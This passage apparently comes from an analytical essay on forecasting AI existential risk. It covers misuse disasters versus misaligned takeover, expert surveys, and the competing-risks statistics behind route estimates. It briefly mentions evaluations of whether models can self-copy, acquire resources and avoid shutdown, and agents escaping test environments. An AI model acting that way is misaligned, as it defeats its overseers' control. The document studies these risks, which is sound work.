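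Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a warning helps only people who are ready to use it. After the September 11 attacks by terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some American officials already wanted to. Politicians who already feared superintelligence could likewise use a disaster caused by a much weaker AI to ban superintelligence. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares want people in governments around the world to prepare for this, but advise them to act on the warnings they already have instead of waiting for a catastrophe.

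The most important preparation for a misuse disaster would be to establish its connection with takeover in advance, since few people would make that connection during a pandemic. Legislators could draft bills that cover the training of models as well as their release. Developers could agree to keep records that would let investigators determine whether AI had helped the attackers. Governments could agree with their rivals beforehand on which events would trigger a pause.

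But companies that want to build defensive AI and officials who want military AI will also have proposals ready when a disaster happens, and theirs will probably have more funding than proposals to slow AI down. The invasion of Iraq after the September 11 attacks shows that a group with a plan can use a shock to advance it, even when the plan has little to do with the shock's cause.

### How forecasters expect to react

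The Forecasting Research Institute has asked people on both sides of the argument about AI risk what they would conclude from a disaster. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study in April and May 2023 that brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. For eight weeks the two groups debated online and in video calls, looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about the longer term. Over the course of the study, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned experts.

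The groups understood each other's arguments well but disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would have goals that led to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. Sceptics expected governments to regulate effectively. One compared humanity to an immune system and said an AI doing something bad would not be enough to raise his forecast, because people would react. Concerned participants replied that regulation usually comes years after the first problems, and that efforts to control nuclear weapons and climate change had fallen short. Their timeline also left society less time to respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

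The participants gave the probability of each event by 2030 and their forecast of existential catastrophe if the event happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the forecast if the event did not happen. The table gives the median for each group.

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Catastrophe risk if it happens | Catastrophe risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large AI disaster | Concerned | 17% | 32% | 22% |
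| | Sceptics | 3% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| Two AI disasters, the second larger (10-minute forecast) | Concerned | 9% | 37% | 23.3% |
| | Sceptics | 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Two AI disasters, the second larger (one-hour forecast) | Concerned | 5% | 17% | 23.4% |
| | Sceptics | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | Concerned | 5% | 9% | 21.8% |
| | Sceptics | 3% | 0.09% | 0.10% |

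After ten minutes' thought, both groups expected disasters to make them more worried. After about an hour on the question of two disasters, the median concerned participant expected to be less worried. This reversal is fragile because only seven concerned participants answered the longer version, of whom four would have lowered their forecasts and three would have raised them. Of the 11 sceptics, eight would have raised their forecasts, two would have lowered them and one would have changed nothing.

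The question also covers more than misuse. It includes harm that AI systems cause on their own, as well as cases like a terrorist using AI to build a much deadlier bioweapon. The first disaster must cause 10,000 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the second 100,000 deaths or $10 billion, so two cyberattacks that killed nobody would qualify if they did enough damage. A panel of researchers must also agree that recent AI made the disasters possible, so the forecasts apply only to disasters that experts have traced to AI and leave out the risk that nobody finds the cause.

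The outcome also isn't exactly a misaligned takeover. The study defines existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which excludes a takeover that leaves most people alive and includes extinction through misuse. Including misuse makes little difference for the concerned group, whose median forecasts in a separate survey were 12% for extinction that AI causes intentionally and 0.5% for extinction that humans cause intentionally with AI.

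The answers on policy support the distinction between restricting releases and slowing development. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that by 2030 the United States would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, and the median sceptic gave 10%, but neither would have changed their forecast of catastrophe if this happened. An enforced international pause would have made the concerned group much less worried, though both groups thought it unlikely. A declared war between major powers would have raised the concerned group's median forecast to 40%. But one sceptic came to suspect that a military AI race might not add much risk, because military systems cut off from the rest of the world could act as a firewall against a misaligned system.

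None of the questions came close to settling the disagreement. The most informative was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5. Questions about disasters were even less informative, partly because both groups thought disasters unlikely. All these forecasts predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed the participants' views of AI and its developers.

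### Separating evidence from effect

The forecasts in the table can't be read as estimates of a disaster's effects, because a disaster is also evidence that the world was already dangerous, as in the earlier example of careless and careful developers. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants took such evidence into account, so the researchers decline to say whether participants thought an event would be good or bad in itself. One concerned participant said METR's findings would make a good policy response more likely but would also suggest that dangerous AI was closer. The participant didn't know how the two would balance.

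In the earlier example, such clues made a disaster with no effect on takeover risk look harmful, but they can also hide a strong protective effect. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safer. In a dangerous world, the chance of a misuse disaster is 60%, and the chance of a later takeover is 40% if no disaster happens. In a safer world, the chances are 20% and 5%. In both, a disaster halves the risk of a later takeover.

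In a hypothetical set of 1,000 futures, 500 are dangerous and 500 are safer. Disasters happen in 300 of the dangerous futures and 100 of the safer ones. Within each group, takeover is half as likely in futures with a disaster as in those without one, at 20% rather than 40% in dangerous futures and 2.5% rather than 5% in safer ones. Across both groups, takeover happens in 62.5 of the 400 futures with a disaster, or 15.6%, and in 100 of the 600 without one (200 dangerous and 400 safer), or 16.7%.

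| | After a disaster | Without a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Share of futures that are dangerous | 75% | 33.3% |
| Takeover risk if disasters had no effect | 31.3% | 16.7% |
| Takeover risk if disasters halve it | 15.6% | 16.7% |

Disasters cut the overall risk of takeover from 22.5% to 16.25%, but a forecaster who only compared the risk after a disaster (15.6%) with the risk without one (16.7%) would conclude that they hardly matter. The two figures are close because a disaster is also evidence that the world is more dangerous, which by itself would raise the estimate from 16.7% to 31.3%.

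A weaker protective effect could make a disaster appear to raise the later risk even while reducing it. If a disaster cut the later risk by 30% instead of half, the risk would be 21.9% after a disaster, compared with 16.7% without one. In this example, any reduction smaller than about 47% gives a higher forecast after a disaster than without one.

The concerned group's increase from 23.3% to 37% in the ten-minute forecasts is therefore compatible with a belief that disasters lower the risk. If two disasters were as strong a sign of danger to these participants as one is in the example, the ten-minute forecasts would imply that the disasters themselves lower the risk by about 15%, and the one-hour forecasts would imply about 61%. Nobody asked the participants how strong a sign of danger the disasters would be, so neither figure is an estimate of the effect. But the direction of a conditional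 forecast doesn't show whether the forecaster expects a disaster to lower the risk.

A better survey question would compare two futures that differ only by luck. It could read, "Terrorists release a pathogen that they designed with AI. In one future it kills a million people. In another, an undetectable flaw makes it die out, and nobody ever learns of the attack. What is the probability of a misaligned takeover by 2100 in each?" The terrorists, the models and the safeguards are the same in both futures, so the deaths are no further evidence of how dangerous the world is. If such attacks are three times as common in dangerous worlds as in safer ones, and the flaw is equally likely in both kinds of world, someone who accepted the example's other figures would answer 15.6% for the first future and 31.3% for the second.

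## What route estimates cannot show about dependence

A perfect forecaster could give, for every future date, the exact chance that each route will have caused the first existential catastrophe by then. These chances, called crude probabilities, would still not show how much safer the world would be with one route closed. That depends on how often another route would have caused a catastrophe if the first had not happened, which nobody can observe. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability, meaning that different models fit every possible observation equally well, so nobody can tell from data alone which is right.

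### Why every dependent model has an independent twin

The traditional model of competing risks assigns each route a date. Let Y₁ be the date on which a misaligned takeover would happen if it were the only danger, and Y₂ the corresponding date for a misuse catastrophe. Either date may be "never". Both are fixed in each possible future, but only the earlier one can be observed. The routes are dependent if learning one date would change the odds for the other.

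The statistician David Cox described the difficulty for two risks in work published in 1959 and 1962, and Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved it for any number. Let T be the earlier of the two dates and D the route it belongs to. However strongly Y₁ and Y₂ depend on each other, there are two independent dates Y₁* and Y₂*, with earlier date T* and route D*, such that

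P(T* ≤ t and D* = k) = P(T ≤ t and D = k)

for every date t and each route k. The proof builds the independent model in four steps.

1. Take the crude probabilities C₁(t) and C₂(t) from the dependent model. The chance of no catastrophe by time t is S(t) = 1 − C₁(t) − C₂(t).
2. Divide the rate at which each crude probability grows by the chance of having survived so far. This gives the cause-specific hazard, λₖ*(t) = Cₖ′(t)/S(t).
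3. Treat each hazard as if it belonged to a route acting alone, so that the chance of escaping route k until t is Hₖ*(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λₖ*(u) du).
4. Draw Y₁* and Y₂* independently, using H₁* and H₂*.

The two hazards in step 2 add up to −S′(t)/S(t), so H₁*(t) × H₂*(t) = S(t), and the new model has the same total risk as the old one. Its crude probability for route k is ∫₀ᵗ S(u) λₖ*(u) du. By step 2 this equals ∫₀ᵗ Cₖ′(u) du = Cₖ(t), the same as in the old model. The construction uses only the dependent model's crude probabilities, so all dependent models with the same crude probabilities have the same independent twin.

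An independent model that matches the observed data can still be badly wrong about everything except the first event. In an example from Tsiatis, the chance that an animal would escape one disease until age t₁ and another until age t₂ is exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂). If the second disease were eliminated, 37% of animals would escape the first until age 10. A correct calculation that assumes independence gives 14%. Tsiatis warned that researchers were often satisfied when their independent models closely matched the observed deaths, even though the match was no evidence of independence.

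More information of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* (Schwarz, Jongbloed and Van Keilegom, 2012) cites a 1991 result by Martin Crowder that the joint distribution stays unidentified even if both net distributions are known exactly. A forecaster who knew both net probabilities for every date could work out the probability that both AI catastrophes would have happened by 2046, but not how long after the first the second would have happened.

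Assuming that competing risks are independent has affected estimates of progress against cancer. Deaths from heart disease in the United States fell dramatically after 1970, while cancer mortality seemed to improve little. *Bounds in competing risks models and the war on cancer* points out that the two diseases probably share causes, so people saved from heart disease may have been unusually likely to get cancer. Without assuming independence, the paper calculated the range of trends compatible with the data and found much larger improvements in cancer than earlier estimates had.

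### One list of probabilities, several possible worlds

Suppose that takeover has a crude probability of 8% over the next 20 years and misuse 4%, for a total of 12%. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 80 end in takeover, 40 end in a misuse catastrophe and 880 escape both. If the routes are independent and their hazards stay in the same two-to-one ratio throughout, takeover is responsible for two thirds of the combined hazard, and its net probability is

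1 − 0.88^(2/3) = 8.17%.

Now suppose instead that every future lost to misuse would otherwise have been lost to takeover later in the same 20 years. If misuse were prevented, takeover would happen in all 120 of the doomed futures, so its net probability is 12%. The published estimates would still be 8% and 4%.

| Futures in which takeover would have followed the misuse catastrophe | Net probability of takeover | Fall in the total if misuse is closed |
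|---|---|---|
| None of the 40 | 8% | 4 points |
| 1.7 of the 40 (independence) | 8.17% | 3.83 points |
| 20 of the 40 | 10% | 2 points |
| All 40 | 12% | 0 points |

The second row also depends on timing. Under independence, the net probability of takeover would be 8/0.96, or 8.33%, if all the misuse risk came before any of the takeover risk, and exactly 8% if the takeover risk came first. This difference is much smaller than the differences between the rows. Someone deciding whether to spend money on biosecurity would want to know which row is true, but they can't work that out from the crude probabilities.

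### Peterson's bounds

The first and last rows are the limits of what is possible in this model. A. V. Peterson derived them in 1976 by splitting the net probability of takeover into two parts:

N₁(t) = P(Y₁ ≤ t and Y₁ < Y₂) + P(Y₁ ≤ t and Y₂ < Y₁).

The first part is the crude probability of takeover. The second covers futures in which misuse came first and takeover would have followed by time t. It can't be negative, and it can't exceed the crude probability of misuse, because misuse must already have happened in all those futures. Therefore

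C₁(t) ≤ N₁(t) ≤ C₁(t) + C₂(t).

The net probability of takeover lies between 8% and 12%, and closing the misuse route lowers the total by 0 to 4 percentage points. By the same argument, the net probability of misuse lies between 4% and 12%, and closing the takeover route lowers the total by 0 to 8 percentage points.

Bedford and Meilijson (1997), in *A Characterization of Marginal Distributions of (Possibly Dependent) Lifetime Variables*, worked out exactly which net probabilities are possible within these bounds. One of their conditions, first noticed by Crowder, is that the gap between a route's net and crude probabilities can never shrink as the period lengthens, because a takeover that would have followed misuse by 2040 would also have done so by 2050. This can be used to check forecasts that cover several dates. A forecaster whose gap is 2 points for 2040 and 1 point for 2050 has made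 a mistake. They also found that the two routes place no joint restriction on each other. Takeover might follow nearly every misuse catastrophe while misuse would hardly ever follow a takeover, so a forecaster has to consider each direction separately.

### When closing one route changes the other

Peterson's bounds hold only if closing the misuse route does not change the date of takeover. Forestalling breaks this assumption, because closing the route also prevents the smaller misuse disasters that might have led to a protective response.

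Suppose that of the 1,000 futures, 40 have a misuse catastrophe, 640 have a lesser misuse disaster and 320 have neither. The chance of takeover is 12.5% without any disaster and 6.25% after a lesser one. Takeover then occurs in 80 futures, so the crude probabilities are still 8% for takeover and 4% for misuse catastrophe.

| Futures | Takeovers with misuse open | Takeovers with misuse closed |
|---|---|---|
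| 40 with a misuse catastrophe | 0 | 5 |
| 640 with a lesser misuse disaster | 40 | 80 |
| 320 with neither | 40 | 40 |
| All 1,000 | 80 | 125 |

Closing the misuse route prevents 40 catastrophes but causes 45 more takeovers, 40 of them in futures where people would otherwise have had a warning. The total rises from 12% to 12.5%, although Peterson's bounds imply that it cannot rise. This result requires strong assumptions, namely that lesser disasters happen in almost two thirds of futures and halve the later risk. If lesser disasters happened in only 30% of futures, closing misuse would lower the total by about two percentage points.

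The bounds can also fail in the other direction. If 20 of the 80 takeovers needed malicious human accomplices, a measure that stopped the accomplices could lower the total by up to 6 points. A reader could not detect either possibility from a list of crude probabilities.

*Understanding competing risks* gives three standard objections to the model's dates: the dependence between them is generally not identifiable, they are hypothetical because nobody can observe them all, and it is doubtful whether they help answer researchers' original question. The second objection seems especially strong for existential catastrophe. If a pathogen kills everyone in 2035, it is hard to say what fact would make it true that a takeover would have happened in 2042. Cause-specific hazards avoid this problem because they describe only the world as it is, but for the same reason they do not show what closing a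 route would achieve.

### What it costs to get an answer

Statisticians can get a single answer by adding assumptions. The most direct way is to assume a copula, a function that combines the chances of escaping each route separately into the chance of escaping both. The copula describes how the routes depend on each other without restricting the net probabilities. If the copula is known, the crude probabilities determine the net ones.

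The dependence between the takeover and misuse dates is hard to know. Clayton and Gumbel copulas are two popular families of models for it, and each has a parameter that sets the strength of the dependence. That strength is often measured by Kendall's tau, which is 0 if the dates are independent and 1 if, of any two possible futures, the one with the earlier takeover date always has the earlier misuse date too. The table applies both families to the 8% and 4% example, again with the hazards in a constant ratio.

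| Kendall's tau | Fall in total if misuse is closed, Clayton | Fall in total if misuse is closed, Gumbel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 points | 3.8 points |
| 0.5 | 3.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 0.8 | 2.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 0.9 | 1.8 points | 0.4 points |

At a tau of 0.5, the choice of copula family affects the result more than moving from independence to a Clayton copula of that strength. Clayton copulas link late catastrophe dates more tightly than early ones, and Gumbel copulas do the opposite. When only 12% of futures end in catastrophe within the period, the early dates determine the result. Few people who say that takeover and misuse are "moderately correlated" have an opinion about whether early or late dates are more tightly linked. Schwarz and colleagues remark that assuming the copula is known is as unrealistic as assuming the risks are independent.

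Lo and Wilke (2022) assume less in *A single risk approach to the semiparametric copula competing risks model*. They choose a family of copulas but not the strength of dependence, and they specify the general form of one risk's hazard, for instance that it is constant. For many families, the data then determine the strength. But if the observed hazards of both AI routes were constant, assuming Clayton's family and a constant net hazard of takeover would imply that the routes are independent. Gumbel's family, which doesn't meet Lo and Wilke's conditions, would fit the same observed hazards with any positive degree of dependence. If no copula were assumed, a constant hazard would narrow takeover's net probability only to between 8.17% and 12%.

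Another approach uses covariates, which are measured characteristics that vary from case to case. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which, with covariates, the result of Cox and Tsiatis no longer holds for two common types of model. More recent work relies on exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that a covariate affects only one of the risks. For example, suppose many worlds differ in whether they screen orders for synthetic DNA and whether they use a better alignment method, and that 80% survive with neither measure, 84% with screening alone and 90% with the alignment method alone. If screening affects only misuse, the alignment method affects only takeover and the routes are independent, then the gains multiply, and 0.80 × 1.05 × 1.125 = 94.5% of worlds with both measures survive. If the dependence instead follows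 a Clayton copula with a tau of 0.5, the figure is 95.8%. We could therefore infer the dependence from the survival rate in worlds with both measures.

The difference is small, so the method needs a lot of data. In *Identifiability and estimation of the competing risks model under exclusion restrictions*, Hiabu, Lo and Wilke (2023) tested a version for continuous covariates on simulated samples of 100,000 cases each. The true tau was 0.2, and the middle 90% of their estimates ran from about 0.21 to 0.24. They report that smaller samples gave very noisy or biased results.

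They also had to assume a copula from the broad Archimedean class, which includes the Clayton and Gumbel families. Shih, Lo and Wilke (2026) drop that assumption in *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks*. With two covariates that affect only the first risk, they can identify just the ratio of the two effects on that risk. For AI, such data might show that one kind of alignment research reduces takeover risk twice as much per dollar as another, but not how likely takeover is or how it depends on misuse.

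Some combinations of assumptions can be tested, although Shih and colleagues call every restriction that yields a more informative answer untestable. Akhmedov (2026), in *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates*, shows that for yes-or-no covariates like the two measures above, an Archimedean copula and the exclusion restrictions together imply patterns that data can contradict. But researchers couldn't tell from a contradiction alone which assumption is false. The copula family may be wrong, the strength of dependence may differ between groups, or a covariate may affect both risks. The last is a real concern for AI, because a misaligned system might also need to order DNA, and screening would then reduce the risk of takeover too. Researchers could apply these methods to simulations, or to lesser incidents at many companies, but not to existential catastrophes,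 because we have only one world to observe.

Better record-keeping helps in a narrower class of models. *Max-Stable Survival Copulas under Dependent Censoring* (Gueye, Helali and Wade, 2026) studies risks linked by common shocks that cause both events at the same moment. The dependence is identifiable if the records list simultaneous events separately, but not if they merge them with one of the two risks. Suppose 1 of takeover's 8 points consists of shocks that set off both catastrophes at once. With constant hazard ratios, the net probability of misuse is then 5.2%. If the forecaster had counted those shocks as takeovers without saying so, that probability could be anywhere from 4.2% to 12%. The model fits a stolen AI system that would have destroyed humanity through either route. It doesn't fit an attack that needs both terrorists and a misaligned system, because closing either route would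 prevent the attack.

A causal model requires different knowledge. It starts from an explicit intervention that prevents the competing events, an approach that *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models* calls transparent. Researchers need to measure the common causes of both events to calculate the result, according to *Estimating causal effects in the presence of competing events using regression standardisation*. Suppose all the risk in the 8% and 4% example comes from a reckless race between developers, which has a 20% chance of happening, and that the routes are independent once a race is under way. In a race, the crude probabilities are 40% and 20%, and the net probability of takeover is 1 − 0.4^(2/3), or 45.7%. Over all futures it is 9.1%, so closing the misuse route lowers the total by 2.9 points instead of 3.8. If the model omits a second common cause, such as lax security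 throughout the industry, 2.9 points is too high.

### Stating the dependence as a judgement

The result of Cox and Tsiatis concerns what data can show, but AI forecasts are judgements. Forecasters have no past existential catastrophes from which to estimate the 8% and 4%. A forecaster willing to guess those numbers can presumably guess the dependence as well.

The simplest way to estimate the gain from closing the misuse route is to guess the fraction f of misuse catastrophes that, if prevented, would have been followed by takeover within the period. In the example, closing misuse then lowers total risk by 4 × (1 − f) points, so a forecaster who guesses 30% expects a gain of 2.8 points.

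Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, offer another way to express the judgement. They take the first event's hazard at a given moment in cases where the other event's date has passed, and divide it by the hazard in cases where it has not. A ratio of 1 gives the usual estimate under independence, and ratios of zero and infinity give Peterson's bounds. They applied the method to 167 prostate cancer patients who had died of heart attacks, pulmonary embolisms or strokes. Under Peterson's bounds, the chance of escaping a fatal heart attack for 38 months, if it had been the only danger, was between 35% and 54%. Assuming a ratio between one half and two narrowed the range to 44–50%.

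The same assumption narrows the range even more in the AI example. With constant hazards, a ratio between one half and two means that closing the misuse route lowers the total by 3.7 to 3.9 points, compared with 0 to 4 under Peterson's bounds. Asking the question in both forms can also expose careless answers. For takeover to follow 30% of misuse catastrophes, its hazard would have to be nearly nine times as high in those futures as in the others. Someone who finds 30% reasonable but a ninefold difference absurd would have to revise one of those judgments, because they are inconsistent.

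A reader can't recover the forecaster's judgement from a published list of crude probabilities, so the forecaster has to publish it separately. Nobody can check that judgement afterwards, because two forecasters who agree on crude probabilities of 8% and 4% will earn the same score whatever happens, even if one puts f at 4% and the other at 100%. A good record at predicting first events is therefore no reason to trust a forecaster about second ones. Finally, f describes only what would have happened if the misuse catastrophe had not occurred and everything else had stayed the same. In the forestalling example, f would have to be 112.5%, which is impossible, to account for the rise in the total. A forecaster who expects misuse disasters to change policy must state that effect as well.

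Such a judgement can still rest on evidence. Tsiatis thought that progress would come from studying how diseases interact, and quoted the biostatistician Chin Long Chiang's question of whether people with heart disease are more likely than others to die of pneumonia. Doctors can partly answer this by studying living patients. Researchers could similarly check whether the AI developers whose models criminals misuse most often are also the ones whose agents most often escape their test environments. A strong association would suggest a common cause, such as poor security, and would be a reason to choose a higher f. It would not be conclusive, because small incidents may have different causes from catastrophes, and nobody would survive the catastrophes to compare them.

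## Why published route estimates and totals do not add up

When forecasters publish a probability for each route and a total, the total should lie between the largest route probability and the sum of them all, as long as the figures describe the same events over the same period. Several well-known estimates seem to break this rule, and it cannot be applied to some other surveys. Some mismatches come from errors of judgement, but others arise even when every respondent is consistent.

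### A part larger than the whole

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" had three wordings, and each respondent saw at most one, chosen at random.

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
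|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second wording is narrower than the first. If terrorists wiped out humanity with a pathogen designed by an obedient AI system, AI advances would have caused the extinction, but people would never have lost control of the AI. Anyone who gave a higher probability to the second question than to the first would be contradicting themselves. But nobody answered both, so the mismatch is between the answers of two different groups.

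Chance is an unlikely explanation. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, and the same two wordings also produced medians of 5% and 10% in 2022. But the medians exaggerate the gap, since the mean rose by only a fifth. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps to 10% once half of respondents answer at least 10%, and that share varied only from 41% to 51% across several versions of the question.

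One possible reason is that a specific cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. In a 1983 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people, and asked others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave the higher probability, although every flood in the second question would also count in the first. Alternatively, some of Grace and colleagues' respondents may have assumed that people would be unable to control AI and estimated the chance that this would lead to catastrophe. They would then have misread the question without misjudging the risk.

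Before the extinction questions, respondents were told to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and they divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a mean of 9%. Largely the same people gave a higher figure, 16.2%, in answer to the direct question about AI advances. They were not told to assume for that question that such machines would exist, which should, if anything, have lowered the figure.

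The survey's forecasts of AI progress were even more sensitive to wording. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the chance that they could take over every occupation did not reach 50% until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The 2023 answers are therefore better evidence of how people respond to such questions than of the size of the risk today.

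### Sums above and below the stated total

Toby Ord's 2020 estimates of existential risk are the best-known list with a total. Aird (2020) recorded most of them in a database of such estimates. For the next hundred years, Ord gave 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made risks, and 1 in 50 for other human-made risks. He gave 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and the remaining entries add about 0.02%. These estimates sum to 19.0%, but Ord gave the total as one in six, or 16.7%.

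If the risks were independent, the total would be 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to one in six. A total of 19.0% is 1 in 5.3, which rounds to one in five. Ord's total therefore fits independent net probabilities better than crude ones. This is weak evidence, though, because Ord wrote that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. The AI estimate alone could then be anywhere from about 3% to 30%, so the 2.3-point gap between 19.0% and one in six is trivial.

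The scope of the AI entry is less clear. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020) lists several things it might cover, including systems that ignore their operators' wishes, systems that try to obey but make catastrophic mistakes, and systems that faithfully serve a malicious operator. Ord concentrates on AI seizing control and describes deliberate misuse and a slow handover of power as "other threats". Those threats might be included in the 10% for AI, included in the entry for other human-made risks, which covers dystopian scenarios, or missing from the table. A reader who adds a separate figure for AI-enabled dictatorship could therefore be filling a gap or counting the same danger twice.

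An entry in the table also doesn't show how much safer the world would be without that danger. Ord gave climate change a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. But in an interview that Aird quotes, he guessed that total risk would fall by 0.1 to 1 percentage points if climate change were not an issue, because international tensions would ease and people working on it could turn to other dangers.

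An older survey has the opposite mismatch. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%. The medians Aird lists for seven specific causes, including 5% each for superintelligent AI and molecular nanotechnology weapons, sum to only 13.6%. Other causes, including other kinds of AI catastrophe, may account for some of the difference. *Existential risk from AI survey results* raises the possibility that participants thought "superintelligent AI" covered less than a quarter of all existential risk from AI.

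The estimates for separate causes also summed to less than the total in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 forecasting tournament mentioned earlier. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) later published its results in a journal article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the superforecasters' median estimates were 4% for nuclear causes, 2.13% for AI, 1.8% for pathogens and 0.05% for natural events other than disease. These sum to 8.0%, compared with a median total of 9.05%. For extinction, the medians for the separate causes sum to about 0.5%, half the median total of 1%.

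In the tournament, AI specialists' median estimate of the risk from AI was 12%, but the 20% total reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* comes from experts in several fields. The difference between the two is therefore not anyone's estimate of the risk from everything except AI. The organisers also left pathogens out of the main tournament, for fear of spreading dangerous ideas, and asked about them in a separate survey.

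### What the newest surveys can show

Two more recent surveys better reflect current opinion. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from May and June 2026 and uses the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. If AI progresses rapidly until 2030, the median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause.

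Each respondent answered both questions, so the institute could calculate AI's share of the total for each person. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Respondents who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without AI was hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share thought the main other dangers were substantial even without AI's involvement. Part of their disagreement is therefore about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. The institute reports no separate forecast for catastrophes without AI, so readers can't check whether the two parts add up to the total. The institute's figures also exclude a takeover that leaves most people alive, and include disasters from which humanity would recover.

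The panel of 272 experts mentioned earlier covered routes in much more detail but gave no total. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned the panel in three rounds between September and November 2025, showing participants one another's anonymous reasoning before they revised their answers. Assuming that organisations and governments did nothing new about AI risk, the panel put 18 risks at 10% or more and the other six at 5% or more, which adds up to at least 210%. Even with "pragmatic" safety measures, the sum exceeds 150%.

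Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results as a high probability of at least one catastrophe, because they didn't ask for that probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. The five risks with the highest average severity had estimated chances of catastrophe of 21.5%, 21.0%, 18.0%, 16.6% and 12.8%. The chance of at least one of these catastrophes would be 21.5% if the other four happened only when the most likely one did, 63% if all five were independent, and 89.9% if no two could happen together.

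The categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping to make a biological weapon could belong under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". The definitions on MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* include deception under both dangerous capabilities and AI pursuing its own goals. "Competitive dynamics" is harmful partly because racing developers release unsafe systems, so a catastrophe caused by such a system could also count under that category.

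Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so the respondents differed from one risk to the next, with between 34 and 163 for each. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be unusually worried about their own subjects. If 24 groups of specialists each overestimate their own risk a little, the errors add up in the total.

The panel's figures look high next to the 2026 survey, even before anyone adds them. In that survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031. The earlier panel gave 21.5% to dangerous capabilities alone by 2030, although its threshold for deaths was more than a million. The panel's definition also included harms such as the collapse of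 democracy, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but 21.5% is surprisingly high for one of 24 categories.

| Estimate | Outcome | Sum of routes or causes | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 conference | Extinction by 2100 | 13.6% (seven causes) | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 8.0% | 9.05% |
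| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | About 0.5% | 1% |
| Expert panel, 2025 | Catastrophic harm from AI by 2030 | At least 210% | Not asked |
| Experts, 2026, rapid AI progress | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | Not asked (AI alone: 10%) | 15% |

### Why medians need not add

Most of the survey figures in the table are medians, which may not add up even when each person's answers do. Suppose three people give crude probabilities for two routes.

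| | Takeover | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Second person | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Third person | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Mean | 3.3% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

The route medians sum to zero while the median total is 10%, even though nobody has made a mistake. This happens because most of the group expects some danger, but no majority agrees on where it will come from. The sum of the medians can also exceed the median total. If the three people instead answered (10, 10), (10, 0) and (0, 10), each route would have a median of 10%, so the medians would sum to 20%, but the median total would still be 10%.

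Means, unlike medians, are guaranteed to add up if the same people give crude probabilities for every route and each person's routes sum to their total. But a few very high answers can pull a mean far above the typical view, as in Grace and colleagues' survey, where the mean was 16.2% and the median was 5%. The safest check is to compare each person's routes with that person's own total before averaging.

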